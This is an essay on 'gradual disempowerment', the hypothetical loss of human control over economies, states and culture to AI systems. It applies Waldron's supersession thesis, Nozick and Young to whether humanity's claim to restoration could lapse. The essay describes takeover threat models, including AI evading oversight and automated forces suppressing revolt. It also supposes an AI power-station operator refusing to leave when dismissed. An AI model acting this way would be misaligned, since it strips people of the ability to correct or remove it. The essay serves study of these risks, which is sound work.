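# Whether humanity's claims to restoration would fade after a gradual disempowerment

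## What would humanity lose in a gradual disempowerment, and what could it ask to have back?

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothetical process in which humanity loses influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, as AI replaces human work and judgement. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper that Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues released in January 2025. A conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The process requires neither a sudden takeover nor the other abrupt events found in better-known accounts of AI catastrophe. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes several of these events, including a nuclear war that AI sets off, an engineered disease and AI models that evade oversight.

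If a gradual disempowerment wronged humanity, which is not obvious when every step was lawful, people would seem to have a claim to get back what they lost. But such claims may not last for ever. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that circumstances can change so much that land settlers unjustly took from colonised peoples becomes justly held, and the duty to return it lapses. Whether humanity's claim could lapse in the same way depends first on what humanity would have lost.

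### How people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions do roughly what people want for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions have always needed people. A company needs staff and customers, an army needs soldiers who turn up and obey, and a government that ruins its taxpayers soon runs short of money. Nobody has ever seen a large economy or a state without this dependence, so it is easy to overlook how much human welfare relies on it. If AI does the work and the thinking more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people. Only votes and purchases will then be left to steer them, and those will weaken too.

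The economic loss starts with wages. Most people have bargaining power because employers want their labour. As employers switch to AI, income moves from workers to whoever owns the AI, human spending shrinks as a share of all spending, and producers have less reason to make what people want. Managers who would rather keep human staff or human decision-makers tend to lose to rivals who use AI instead.

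A state that doesn't depend on its citizens for revenue has less reason to look after them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for taxing AI use before it is too late, draws a comparison with rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments get most of their income from oil. A government funded mostly by taxes on AI companies would be in the same position. The paper also claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which is false of Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi case is arguably more instructive without that claim, since many citizens there live comfortably but none can vote in a national election.

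Culture would change as well. So far, people have learned what to value from stories, arguments and art made almost entirely by other people, and they have kept one another company. AI can supply all of this in greater volume, and possibly in forms that exploit human weaknesses.

These losses would reinforce one another. Voters might try to use the state to protect human jobs, for example, but companies that gain from automation can spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, which lets them automate further and grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively than human staff did. In an August 2025 interview, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that humans could lose control of the future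 even if every AI faithfully followed its operators' goals. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but this is one researcher's guess, and "doom" here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is not quite the same as disempowerment.

The original paper describes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, humans stay well off but lose their share of control. People might be richer than they are today but have no say in which large projects go ahead, or they might have good public services from a government that their votes no longer affect. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare the relative form, in the case of culture, to the experience of Indigenous peoples in North America. They do not consider what those peoples'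 claims to land and self-government might imply for everyone else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". No law of nature would stop people from taking control again, but the ordinary means of correction depend on the same systems that have drifted from human control. Voters act through states, consumers through markets, and campaigners through a shared culture. Revolt has been the last resort, and revolts have often succeeded because soldiers and police refused to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces would remove the possibility of refusal.

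Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, call disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. Both losses could occur even if people survived and prospered materially. Handing decisions to machines is not enough, because people may keep the right to overrule or replace them. There could therefore be a period, perhaps a long one, when humanity had lost control but could still regain it. A claim to restoration would matter most in practice during that period.

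### Resistance and reversal

People may resist gradual disempowerment more than the scenario assumes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out people who notice what is happening and fight it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Similarly, American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison the data that models learn from. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could.

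Jedlička imagines two hostile camps, "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI and "anti-AI radicals" whom it has left worse off. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely. The paper's title refers to the moment when the expectation of very advanced AI is alone enough to provoke a reaction that redirects or halts the technology.

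History gives this argument mixed support. The machine-breakers did resist, but their direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička concedes, and the machines stayed. Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or for good, that some paths may end in the same disempowerment the gradual scenarios describe, and that even peaceful coexistence with AI could leave humans permanently without control. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt too, but they expect AI-run security forces to contain it. Nobody yet has the evidence to settle how well a population could resist such forces.

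Jedlička gives reasons to think humanity is less likely to lose control, so the objection is serious for forecasting. It matters less to whether humanity's claim to have control back would fade with time, because that question assumes control has already been lost. But the critique also changes the picture of a disempowered world, and some of those changes affect the claim. If people fought and lost, it would be hard to argue that they agreed to the outcome. And if a few countries kept control, or if millions of "loyalists" sided with the new order and did well out of it, it would be less clear who could bring the claim and against whom, because humanity would not be a single victim facing a single wrongdoer.

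Gradual disempowerment is getting public attention. In October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* reported researchers' view that the time to prepare for it is now; one of them called it "a civilization-scale problem". Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, covered the same story and quoted Jay Chooi, whose company evaluates robots in the workplace and who ranks this risk first. The same month Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, doubted that a sudden takeover is likely for now, since AI agents are much more capable than they are reliable. Skorburg worries more that people will close that gap by rebuilding human work around AI. On 1 December Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, wrote in TIME that the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. One sceptic,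 the security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, dismissed the arguments for AI doom as "sci-fi" in an ABC News story, although that story was about sudden rather than gradual doom.

### What humanity could ask for

If a gradual disempowerment wrongs people, they might ask for resources, for authority over their own affairs, or for redress for the wrong. These are separate claims, and one could fade while another remained.

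In an absolute disempowerment, people lack resources they used to have, such as land, energy, housing, machinery and income, and it makes sense to ask for them back. In a relative disempowerment, people may own as much as they ever did, or more, but their share of the total has shrunk. Much of that total is new wealth that AI systems produced and no human ever held, so it would be odd to ask for its return. Humanity might still deserve a larger share, but the argument would have to be about fair distribution, because an appeal to past taking would not be enough.

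Authority is harder to define. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can control their affairs without commanding any AI, and they can lose control without any AI gaining it. A population whose AI administrators foresaw and met its every need would get most of what it wants, but it would no longer decide what to aim at, so it would have lost half of what the definition requires. The paper also reports three forms of disempowerment from earlier work by Bales: domination, where AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key part in deciding humanity's future. Money would partly remedy incapacitation but do little about domination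 or disenfranchisement, and a relative disempowerment could consist entirely of those two. Authority is therefore the main part of humanity's claim in the milder scenario, and a large part of it in the harsher one.

Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they are not judging whether today's institutions are just, but that question affects what people would ask to restore. Humanity does not now govern itself as one body. States, companies and voters hold authority very unevenly, and a return to the exact position before AI would give most of it to those who already had the most. The claim to restoration makes better sense as a demand that people govern themselves again, with room to argue about how, than as a demand for the institutions of a particular year.

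Redress is for the wrong itself rather than for the things lost. It might be an acknowledgement, an apology, or payment for the years people spent without a say. Humanity could ask for it even after getting back everything it had lost.

In law, restitution means giving back what was taken, whether property or the power to govern. Compensation means making up for a wrong or a loss by other means. A thief who returns a stolen violin makes restitution. If the violin has burned, the thief owes its price instead, and in either case may also owe the violinist something for missed concerts. Both remedies respond to dispossession, the state of being without something one was entitled to, which can last long after the taking is over. Humanity's claim to restoration is a group's claim to restitution, meaning the return of resources or authority. If that claim lapsed, compensation might still be due.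 But it is doubtful that self-government has a price in the way a violin does. A guaranteed income for everyone would count as compensation for losing it, but many people would consider that a poor exchange.

### Claims that nobody can enforce and claims that no longer hold

When Kulveit and colleagues call the loss irreversible, they mean that people could not get control back. That leaves open whether people would still have a right to it. If a debtor flees abroad, the lender's claim is unenforceable but still valid, because the debtor still owes the money. If the lender forgives the debt, the claim is no longer valid, even if the debtor comes home rich. Waldron's argument is about validity, and so is the question of whether humanity's claim would fade.

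A valid claim to restoration can exist without the power to enforce it, and vice versa. People might have a valid claim against rulers, human or artificial, whom nothing could compel to honour it. Or they might regain the strength to retake control after their claim had lapsed, and using it could wrong those who had come to depend on the new order. A valid claim can still matter when nobody can enforce it, because those in charge might honour it voluntarily if they care at all about justice. Engineers who wanted AI systems to respect people's rights would also have to decide which rights still stood.

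Philosophical work on whether such claims lapse, including Waldron's, concerns land and peoples. No published work seems to have connected it to Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment by treating humanity as the dispossessed party, so applying it to humanity is an extension that may fail in places. The cases are similar enough in that a group lives on under an order it did not choose, generations pass, and new arrangements form around the original taking. They differ in what was taken and who holds it now. A people's land is usually still there, with clear boundaries, and the families now living on it need somewhere to live. Authority over a civilisation's future has no such boundaries, and it is an open question whether AI systems have needs that count in the way those families' needs do.

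## How can a situation that began as a wrong become just?

Waldron (1992) first worked out what he calls the supersession thesis in *Historic Injustice*, where he applied it to New Zealand, his home country. An article of the same year stated it in general terms. Gordon Christie quotes the definition in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*. If circumstances change, an act that was unjust when it was done may turn, "so far as its ongoing effect is concerned, into a just situation", and Waldron then says that the injustice "has been superseded". The dispossession that follows a taking may therefore stop being wrong, even though the taking will always have been wrong.

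In *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, Waldron (2004) outlines how an unjust situation could become just. Wrongful acts leave a people without resources it is entitled to. Circumstances then change so drastically that, although the people still doesn't have its old resources, nobody any longer lacks anything they are entitled to. Waldron allows that the people's descendants might still have too little in the new situation. If so, anyone could recognise and correct that injustice without knowing about the original taking, just as one can see that a hungry person needs food without asking how they became hungry.

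In humanity's case, S1 would be a world in which people had wrongfully lost control of their affairs. Their claim to restoration would lapse if something turned that world into an S2, where they still lacked control but their lack of it had become just.

### The waterholes

Waldron's main illustration is a large plain on which several groups have each taken a waterhole. There is enough water for everyone, so each group may use its own waterhole without asking and may tell outsiders to use theirs. Then an ecological disaster dries up every waterhole in the east except one, which belongs to group G. A neighbouring group, F, now has nothing to drink. G acquired its waterhole fairly, but it may no longer keep F out. Waldron thinks G is also no longer entitled to use the water freely and may have to draw up a rationing scheme for everyone in the east.

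Now suppose that F's members act before the drought, while water is still plentiful. Out of greed, they force G to share its waterhole and refuse to share their own. This is plainly unjust. Later the drought comes, and G's waterhole is again the only one left in the east. F's members are drinking there because of their earlier incursion, but they would now be entitled to drink there anyway. Waldron concludes that their use of the water is no longer an injustice and has become part of what justice requires.

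Waldron gives no quantities, but invented ones can show the point at which the unjust situation becomes just. Suppose each group has 100 members, and each member needs 20 litres of water a day to survive and 50 to live well, counting animals and crops. Each group then needs 2,000 litres a day to survive and 5,000 to live well. Each waterhole yields 5,000 litres a day, and group F takes 2,000 litres a day from group G's.

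| Litres a day | Before the drought | After the drought |
|---|---|---|
| F's own waterhole yields | 5,000 | 0 |
| G's waterhole yields | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| F would have, if G shut it out | 5,000 | 0 |
| G has left, if F takes 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Before the drought, G could shut F out and F would still have all the water it needs to live well. After the drought, shutting F out would kill all 100 of its members, while G would have more than enough water to survive even if F kept taking the same 2,000 litres. If G may exclude F for as long as F can survive on its own water, exclusion becomes wrong once F's waterhole yields less than 2,000 litres a day. If it yielded 1,500, F would be entitled to 500 litres of G's water, and the other 1,500 it takes would still be stolen.

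The example would not work if the drought were worse. If G's waterhole yielded only 3,000 litres, it couldn't keep both groups alive, and it is far from clear that G would have to share. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, avoids this problem by retelling the example with interstellar explorers who crash-land on a small planet. The planet has three bundles of resources, each enough for one group to flourish. A disaster destroys one bundle, and the group that relied on it has to share another group's. Both groups can survive on the shared bundle, although neither flourishes as before.

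So far the drought is pure bad luck, and F would have needed help even if it had stayed at home. Waldron then changes the story so that F's incursion partly causes its need. If F's members had stayed at their own waterhole, they could have moved to others in the west when it dried up, but the journey from G's waterhole, where they have settled, is too long. Waldron grants that they brought this on themselves and deserve less water, but many of their infant children would die on the trek west, and the children didn't commit the injustice that put them there. G therefore has to share, at least until F's people can practicably move elsewhere.

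This version is closest to humanity's situation, because many of the changes that might undercut humanity's claim would be effects of the disempowerment itself. For example, people might forget how to run a power grid because AI systems had run it for decades. Waldron's example of the stranded children suggests that the effects of a wrong can sometimes count against a claim to restoration. If they never could, humanity's claim would be fairly safe.

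Lukas Meyer, in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution*, reads the waterhole argument more narrowly. On Meyer's reading, it relies on a need that is extreme and that arose from circumstances beyond the control of those in need, and one may doubt that both conditions are fully met even in very old cases of injustice. The adults who invaded meet only the first condition, but the stranded infants meet both, since nobody chooses where to be born. Meyer's conditions therefore fit the infants' case if they are applied to the people who now need the water and not to whoever did the original wrong.

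### What the thesis implies

Waldron thinks no one can reasonably deny that supersession is possible. Whether a group may take a waterhole for its exclusive use depends on circumstances, such as how much water there is for others. Circumstances therefore also affect whether an outsider who uses the waterhole wrongs the group, because using it is a wrong only if the group was entitled to keep others out. If circumstances change, a use that was wrong when the outsider arrived can later become permissible. Anyone who denies this has to believe that an entitlement, once acquired, stays the same whatever happens to everyone else.

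Harrison describes the demands of present justice as overriding older claims, as does Lambrecht (2025) in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*. This suggests that the old claim still exists but is outweighed by a stronger one. Waldron goes further, holding that after the drought F's continued use of the water is not an injustice at all, so it gives G nothing to seek a remedy for. Whether F owes G compensation for the original incursion is a separate question.

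In Waldron's argument, an unjust situation can become just because circumstances change, not merely because time passes. Relevant changes often come with time, as new generations are born and expectations settle, but one dry year is enough in the example of the plain. Lambrecht writes that the thesis seems to require a lot of time to pass. That is right for Lambrecht's example, in which families have built their lives on stolen land over generations, but wrong for droughts. A disempowered humanity's claim might therefore survive for centuries if nothing relevant changed, or fail within a year because of one emergency.

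Waldron does not excuse the original wrong. If someone is about to commit an injustice, others should stop it, and if it has just happened, they should reverse it as soon as they can. He insists that the chance of a just outcome many decades later is no reason to leave an unjust situation alone. An act can have been wrong even if its results are now just, because the two judgements concern different circumstances. Waldron accepts a distressing consequence of this view. Ethnic cleansing is a crime that people should resist and courts should punish, but if it succeeds and the expelled population has no real prospect of returning, just arrangements have to fit the population that is there. Many readers object that this creates a moral hazard, because people may do wrong if they expect to keep the benefit.

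Supersession isn't inevitable. Circumstances may stay the same in every relevant way, or they may change and make the injustice worse. If G's waterhole shrank while F's overflowed, F would have even less excuse for drinking from G's.

### New Zealand

New Zealand became part of the British Empire in 1840, when Maori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi. They ceded sovereignty to the Crown and gave it the right to buy land before anyone else could. In return, the Crown promised to protect their property, authority and way of life. It often broke those promises. In the South Island it acquired 34 million acres from the Ngai Tahu people for just over £14,750, or about a tenth of an old penny an acre, and left them about a thousandth of that area for their own use. The Waitangi Tribunal, which New Zealand's government set up in 1975 to examine such grievances, found that the British had acted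 unconscionably. Waldron doesn't dispute that this was a grave injustice.

Waldron argues that circumstances have since changed too much for justice to require anything like the distribution of 1840. The settled population is about twenty times as large, and many people have both Maori and European ancestors. Millions of New Zealanders of non-Maori descent have nowhere to go. Britain is on the other side of the world, its government has made clear they would not be welcome, and most of them have no right to live there. Perhaps the settlers could once reasonably have gone home, as colonists elsewhere did when their colonies failed, but he thinks that time has long passed.

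The resources have also changed. New farming, mining and fishing methods have transformed what the country can produce, mountainous land has become farmable, and most people, Maori included, live in cities that did not exist in 1840. Someone who asked for the return of what was taken would be asking for things the original owners never had.

Waldron argues against reversion, the proposal that land titles and powers of government should go back to their original holders, who would then set the terms on which everyone else used the country's resources. Supporters often present reversion as a way to end a continuing injustice, but if supersession has occurred, that injustice has already ended. Waldron still thinks Maori are owed apologies and acknowledgement, and perhaps symbolic compensation.

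The population figures support only part of this conclusion. They show that it would be wrong to expel the settlers' descendants, but land or authority could revert to Maori with hardly anyone having to leave. Maori could in principle own the farms and charge rent, or have a privileged role in government. To rule this out, Waldron has to rely on his broader claim that the people now living in a place should share it on fair terms, however they came to be there. He recognises a similar gap when writing about Israel and the Palestinians. He argues that the presence of Jewish Israelis in Israel cannot now be regarded as unjust, but that this alone doesn't settle whether Palestinian refugees have a right to return.

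After a gradual disempowerment, it might be wrong to switch off the AI systems that ran the world, either because people relied on them or because the systems had interests of their own. But that wouldn't by itself entitle the systems to go on governing.

Waldron acknowledges that his background affects his views. His ancestors came to the South Island from England and Ireland, and one great-grandfather was a labourer on the kind of sheep farm whose title the Tribunal's findings call into question. Someone whose ancestors lost the land might weigh the same changes differently, though this doesn't make Waldron's argument wrong.

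### Which changes count

Waldron names three kinds of change that might supersede an injustice, and he doesn't think that the list is complete.

One way is through changes in population, resources and geography, as in New Zealand and on the plain. The most important factor is the presence of many people who have no practicable choice but to stay and live on what is there. In a 2004 article, Waldron applies this idea to the Israeli settlements in the territories that Israel occupied in 1967. He regards their establishment as unjust and finds that no such change has yet superseded the injustice. The settlers aren't stranded, because all the settlements are within a day's walk of a state that would take them back.

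A situation that began as a wrong can also become just as people's attachments and expectations change. People grow attached to what they have held for a long time, and those who lost it have to build their lives around something else. Law can speed this up. If courts and officials protect an unjust holding for long enough, people reasonably plan their lives around it, and it may become wrong to disappoint them.

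The last is a change in the balance of forces. Waldron takes this from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that property begins as a kind of truce. People seize what they can and defend what they have until a stable pattern emerges. Then everyone can gain by agreeing to leave one another's possessions alone, because they avoid fighting and can start to trade. On Hume's account, holdings are neither just nor unjust before such an agreement exists, so there would be no original wrong to supersede. Waldron therefore imagines a conquest that upsets an existing truce. Newcomers seize land in breach of the old, weakened rules. After years of conflict, a new balance emerges, and with it a new truce that recognises some of what the newcomers took.

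In this kind of supersession, the standard of justice changes along with the facts, whereas in the drought the same principle about thirsty people and available water applies throughout. The Humean version also gives the newcomers little protection. They get no right to win from it, and they can't appeal to it if the people they displaced fight back, since those people are also helping to determine the new balance.

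A truce would be the least promising form of supersession for a disempowered humanity to rely on, and perhaps also the least convincing for AI systems to invoke. Each side needs something to gain from a truce. If automated forces could take whatever their controllers wanted with few losses, the controllers would have no reason to agree to one and would simply dominate the other side.

Someone has to decide which of these changes matter. Waldron himself wrote in 1992 that everything depends on "which circumstances are taken to be morally significant". Christie, an Indigenous legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, objects that writers on supersession decide this almost entirely from within their own tradition. They assume, following John Locke, that people acquire land by working on it, or they focus on land's part in an owner's plans, and then ask whether those links have weakened.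 They leave out Indigenous understandings of how a people belongs to its land, whether anyone can give land up, and which later changes could affect the bond. Christie doesn't set out to refute the thesis, and the objection leaves its logic intact. But it makes any particular finding of supersession less secure, because the finding may rest on a list of relevant changes that the dispossessed people never accepted. Humanity would have the same complaint if AI systems, or the few people who owned them, decided which changes had cancelled its claim.

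### How much weight the past keeps

Waldron says the thesis also expresses an attitude that justice is mainly about the people and resources of the present, though it may still refer to the past, for example to what people deserve or have earned. On this view, people who find themselves unavoidably living side by side, an idea he takes from Immanuel Kant, must share the resources around them "as though they were a new community", even if some of them are there because of a wrong.

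One can accept the thesis but reject this attitude. The University of Graz's *Historical injustice and changing circumstances*, which describes a research project that ran from 2017 to 2022, treats whether justice should be backward-looking or forward-looking as a separate question from Waldron's particular account of supersession. Supporters of the bare thesis need only accept that a claim based on the past must give way at some point if circumstances change enough. That is hard to deny, though how soon the claim must give way is disputed.

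Two supporters of the bare thesis can agree that F may drink from G's waterhole if its own dries up completely, but disagree about what F may take after a smaller loss. Suppose that F's waterhole falls from 5,000 litres a day to 4,000, while G's still supplies 5,000. Someone who thinks that justice means equal shares of whatever there is now would give each group 4,500, so F could rightfully take 500 litres a day from G. Someone who thinks that G's historic claim can be overridden only to prevent death would give F none of G's water, because F can survive on half of what it has.

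The strength of humanity's claim to govern itself depends a great deal on which view is right. If only dire need can override past entitlements, the claim would probably survive in a rich and stable world run by AI, where handing back authority would endanger nobody. If justice depends mainly on what arrangement serves everyone fairly now, the claim would be weaker in that world, but it might not disappear. People alive at the time could still argue that a fair arrangement must give them a say, whether or not their ancestors had one.

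Lukas Meyer and Timothy Waligore, who both worked on the Graz project, also distinguish degrees and kinds of supersession. Supersession is full if nothing remains of the claim to restitution, and partial if the claim still affects how people share the thing. After the drought, G's waterhole yields 5,000 litres a day for both groups. Full supersession might mean 2,500 litres each, regardless of who was there first. Partial supersession might give F the 2,000 litres it needs to survive and leave G with 3,000, because the waterhole was G's and F came by force. The Graz team began with a version of the thesis on which need can shift the focus of justice from the past to the future, but they came to reject the idea that claims based on the past become irrelevant whenever people are in need.

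Supersession can also be dormant or final. If it is dormant, the claim revives when circumstances change back, so F would have to leave once its own waterhole refilled. Waldron suggests something like this when he remarks that G must share until F's people can move. If it is final, the claim never revives, perhaps because F's descendants have lived beside G's waterhole for so many generations that it would be wrong to expel them even after the rains returned.

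These distinctions can combine in any way. Supersession could be full but dormant, with the groups taking equal rations during the drought and F going home afterwards. It could also be partial but final, with F staying for good while G kept the larger ration or the last word on the rules.

In a 2022 reply to critics, Waldron conceded that supersession is a matter of degree and that his waterholes example lies at one end of the range. But he did not accept that the original owners must always keep some advantage. In his view, supersession can sometimes be complete, in which case neither how the newcomers arrived nor who was there first reduces their rights. He and his critics therefore still disagree about whether history can ever stop mattering to who gets what.

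The intermediate possibilities may be the most realistic for humanity. Suppose AI systems had run a country's hospitals, power grid and farms for so long that people could not take over without many deaths. It might be wrong to hand everything back at once. But if people could learn the work in twenty years, humanity's claim to run those services would be dormant until then. If the claim were only partly superseded, people could meanwhile insist on setting the rules that the AI systems had to follow, since they could do that without running the services themselves.

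## Would a gradual disempowerment wrong anyone if each step were lawful or agreed?

Supersession requires an original injustice. Waldron points out that people who think Israel's founding was just have no reason to ask whether later events superseded an injustice. Similarly, if humanity lost control through steps that wronged nobody, it would have no claim to restitution that could fade. It might still object to how AI systems governed it, but that objection would be about the present.

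### Four routes

Suppose a country has 100 towns, each of which owns a power station, and a company whose managers and engineers are all AI systems ends up running all the stations. This same outcome could come about in at least four morally different ways.

The company might use force or fraud, such as seizing stations or hiding a clause in a contract. It might manipulate consent through AI assistants that advise town councillors for years and gradually make them distrust their own engineers. It might make deals that everyone accepts, in which some towns sell their stations, some exchange them for shares and others hire the company to run them. Or parliament might order every town to use AI operators because factories are moving to neighbouring countries where automated power is cheaper.

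Kulveit and colleagues expect legal changes to go further. Governments might bypass human input because it causes errors and delays, or openly decide to remove people from some critical processes. If AI systems also draft and interpret legislation, citizens may be unable to understand the rules without AI help. The laws that make these changes could each pass by the proper procedure.

A town gives up its right to its station by selling it, but not by hiring an operator. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between AI and human institutions, describes AI's legitimacy as entirely borrowed from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on it. If so, whoever lent the authority should be able to take it back. But Sienicki and Sienicki warn that formal authority could outlast effective influence. A town might keep the right to dismiss its operator long after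 everyone else who could run the station had retired.

If the town dismissed the operator and the operator refused to leave, the refusal would wrong the town, even though the town had agreed to everything before it. The injustice that gives humanity a claim could therefore come very late in the process.

### Nozick's test

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the American libertarian Nozick (1974) strictly defends the idea that free and lawful steps wrong nobody. He thought that whether people's holdings are just depends on how they came to have them. His principle of acquisition covers how people may come to own things that nobody owned before. His principle of transfer covers how they may pass those things on, for instance by sale, gift or bequest but not by theft or fraud. If someone breaks either principle, a principle of rectification requires moving holdings towards what people would probably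 have had without the injustice.

His best-known example is about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. Suppose everyone starts with whatever share is fair, and a million fans each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play. He ends up with $250,000, far more than anyone else. But the fans chose to pay, and people who stayed at home still have what they had before, so nobody can demand the money back. The book is not about AI, but its reasoning carries over easily. If people freely paid AI companies for better and cheaper services until those companies owned nearly everything, there would be nothing to rectify.

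Under Nozick's principles, any of the 100 towns should get its station back if it lost it through force or fraud, but not if it sold it freely. Manipulation is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as fraud. Lying to councillors about a station's safety record is fraud, but flattering them until they stop listening to anyone else probably isn't, since human salespeople lawfully do that all the time. The principles also allow only an owner to transfer what they own, so a law ordering towns to hand over their stations would be unjust to any town that objected, however large the majority in parliament. A law that just let the company make offers would take nothing from anyone, and neither would foreign competition.

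Nozick's views also bear on self-government, though it isn't quite a holding. He thought a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery, so he would presumably let them hand control of their own lives to an AI. But nobody could sell a neighbour's freedom. He also denied that people have a right to a say in a decision just because it affects them, if someone else has the right to make it. Much of humanity's present influence is a say of this kind, exercised through wages, purchases and custom, so on his view people could lose it without being wronged.

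Nozick makes one important exception, which he adapts from John Locke. Nobody may take ownership of something if this leaves others worse off than if they had stayed free to use it, unless the owner compensates them. The restriction still applies when the property is later sold, which Nozick calls its "historical shadow". Since no one may take all the drinkable water in the world, no one may buy it all either. Someone might try by secretly bidding to every owner at once, so that each sells believing the others still have water for sale. No single sale breaks the rule, but all of them together do. Similarly, if the company secretly bought all 100 power stations on one day, while each town expected to buy electricity from the others, it could not charge whatever it liked, and it might not be entitled to own them all.

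This exception is narrow. Nozick does not count competition as the relevant kind of harm, so a worker who loses a job to AI has no complaint under it. He also thinks that a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals deprives nobody by refusing to sell it cheaply, and an AI developer might say the same about a model. He sets the baseline so low that he expects only catastrophes to push people below it. The exception could help people in an absolute disempowerment, if AI-run businesses had bought up the land and energy they needed to live, but it would not help people who had lost power and still lived comfortably.

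A series of free transfers also gives good title only if the property was justly acquired in the first place. The Marxist philosopher Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, says that full private ownership brings almost unlimited rights to sell and bequeath, so Nozick's theory depends heavily on how ownership first arose. Many real titles go back to conquest or broken promises, like those of the South Island sheep farms. An AI company that bought one of these farms honestly would still have a doubtful title to it. But the claim to rectification would belong to Ngai Tahu, and humanity as a whole couldn't use it.

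### Pressure, ignorance and people who never agreed

Many towns might sell only because they were losing factories to towns that had already sold. For Nozick, other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. The first towns had a right to sell, so by his test their actions didn't make the later sales involuntary. One can reasonably reject this test and say that a choice between selling and ruin isn't real consent. That makes it harder to say that people agreed to be ruled by AI, but it does less to show who should give what back, since the towns that applied the pressure were under pressure themselves. The case for restitution is much stronger if someone made a wrongful threat, for example if the company threatened to sabotage the power lines of any town that refused.

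Ignorance is a better reason to reopen a deal. Someone who signs a contract without knowing that it is irreversible has not agreed to lose the thing for good. If the company knew and kept quiet, this is close to fraud. If nobody knew, it is a shared mistake, and courts sometimes undo contracts for that reason. *The Digital Gorilla* calls the consent behind AI's authority "procedural rather than deliberative", which suggests that people accept AI decisions without ever weighing whether they should. But gradual disempowerment has been in the news for some time, and the claim of ignorance weakens as people learn more about it.

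People may be manipulated without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, examines "situational disempowerment", which roughly means that dealing with an AI leaves a person's beliefs, values or actions out of line with reality or with what they care about. The paper distinguishes this from deference, which isn't always a problem, as when someone follows a good doctor's advice. It also describes how the effect could spread, since teams of humans and AI might be efficient enough to outcompete purely human teams even if their work departs from human values. Consent given with distorted judgement is worth less, even if nobody meant to distort it. But to get something back, people would probably have to show which decisions the distortion changed, and that could be very difficult after decades of daily AI use.

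Some people never agree to the deals. Cohen (2009), in *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain*, denies that people who take no part in a deal really keep what they had, because what they can do with their share depends on how much others have. A family with $100,000 can bid for a house if its neighbours have about the same, but not if one of them has $10 million. Third parties, including people not yet born, may therefore have an interest in stopping the deal. Similarly, a town that refused to sell would still own its station, but it could no longer buy from independent neighbours or hire their engineers.

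But having an interest in something doesn't by itself create a right to it. A baker has an interest in stopping a better bakery from opening next door, but no right to stop it. Cohen's argument is best read as a case for limiting how much anyone may own. That is a claim about fair distribution, and it doesn't show that anyone took the lonely town's property.

Whether later generations have a complaint depends on what their ancestors gave up. Parents may sell the family farm, and children who hoped to inherit it have no claim on the buyer. But a generation cannot sell its grandchildren's say over their own lives, because it never owned that. Even if all their grandparents had voted for AI rule, people born under it could object that they had no say, and their complaint would be about their own treatment rather than a lost inheritance.

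### Injustice without a wrongdoer

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argues that there can be injustice even when no person or company has done anything wrong. In Young's definition, structural injustice exists when institutions together put large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while letting other people dominate or giving them abundant resources. Everyone involved may be pursuing ordinary goals and following accepted rules.

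Young's main example is the clothing industry. Workers in sweatshops, some of them 13 or 14 years old, typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons. Factory owners say they would go out of business if they paid more. Exporters press them to keep costs low, and are themselves under pressure from retailers. One American retailer had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. Some people in the chain do commit crimes, such as managers who hire thugs to beat workers, and Young wants courts to punish them. But if one factory closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

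Gradual disempowerment could follow the same pattern. Each company automates to keep up with its rivals, each state fears falling behind, and together their actions threaten nearly everyone with domination. This extends Young's account to AI, and the fit is imperfect. Retailers and shoppers benefit from sweatshops without becoming sweatshop workers, whereas many people who gained from AI at first might later lose control along with everyone else.

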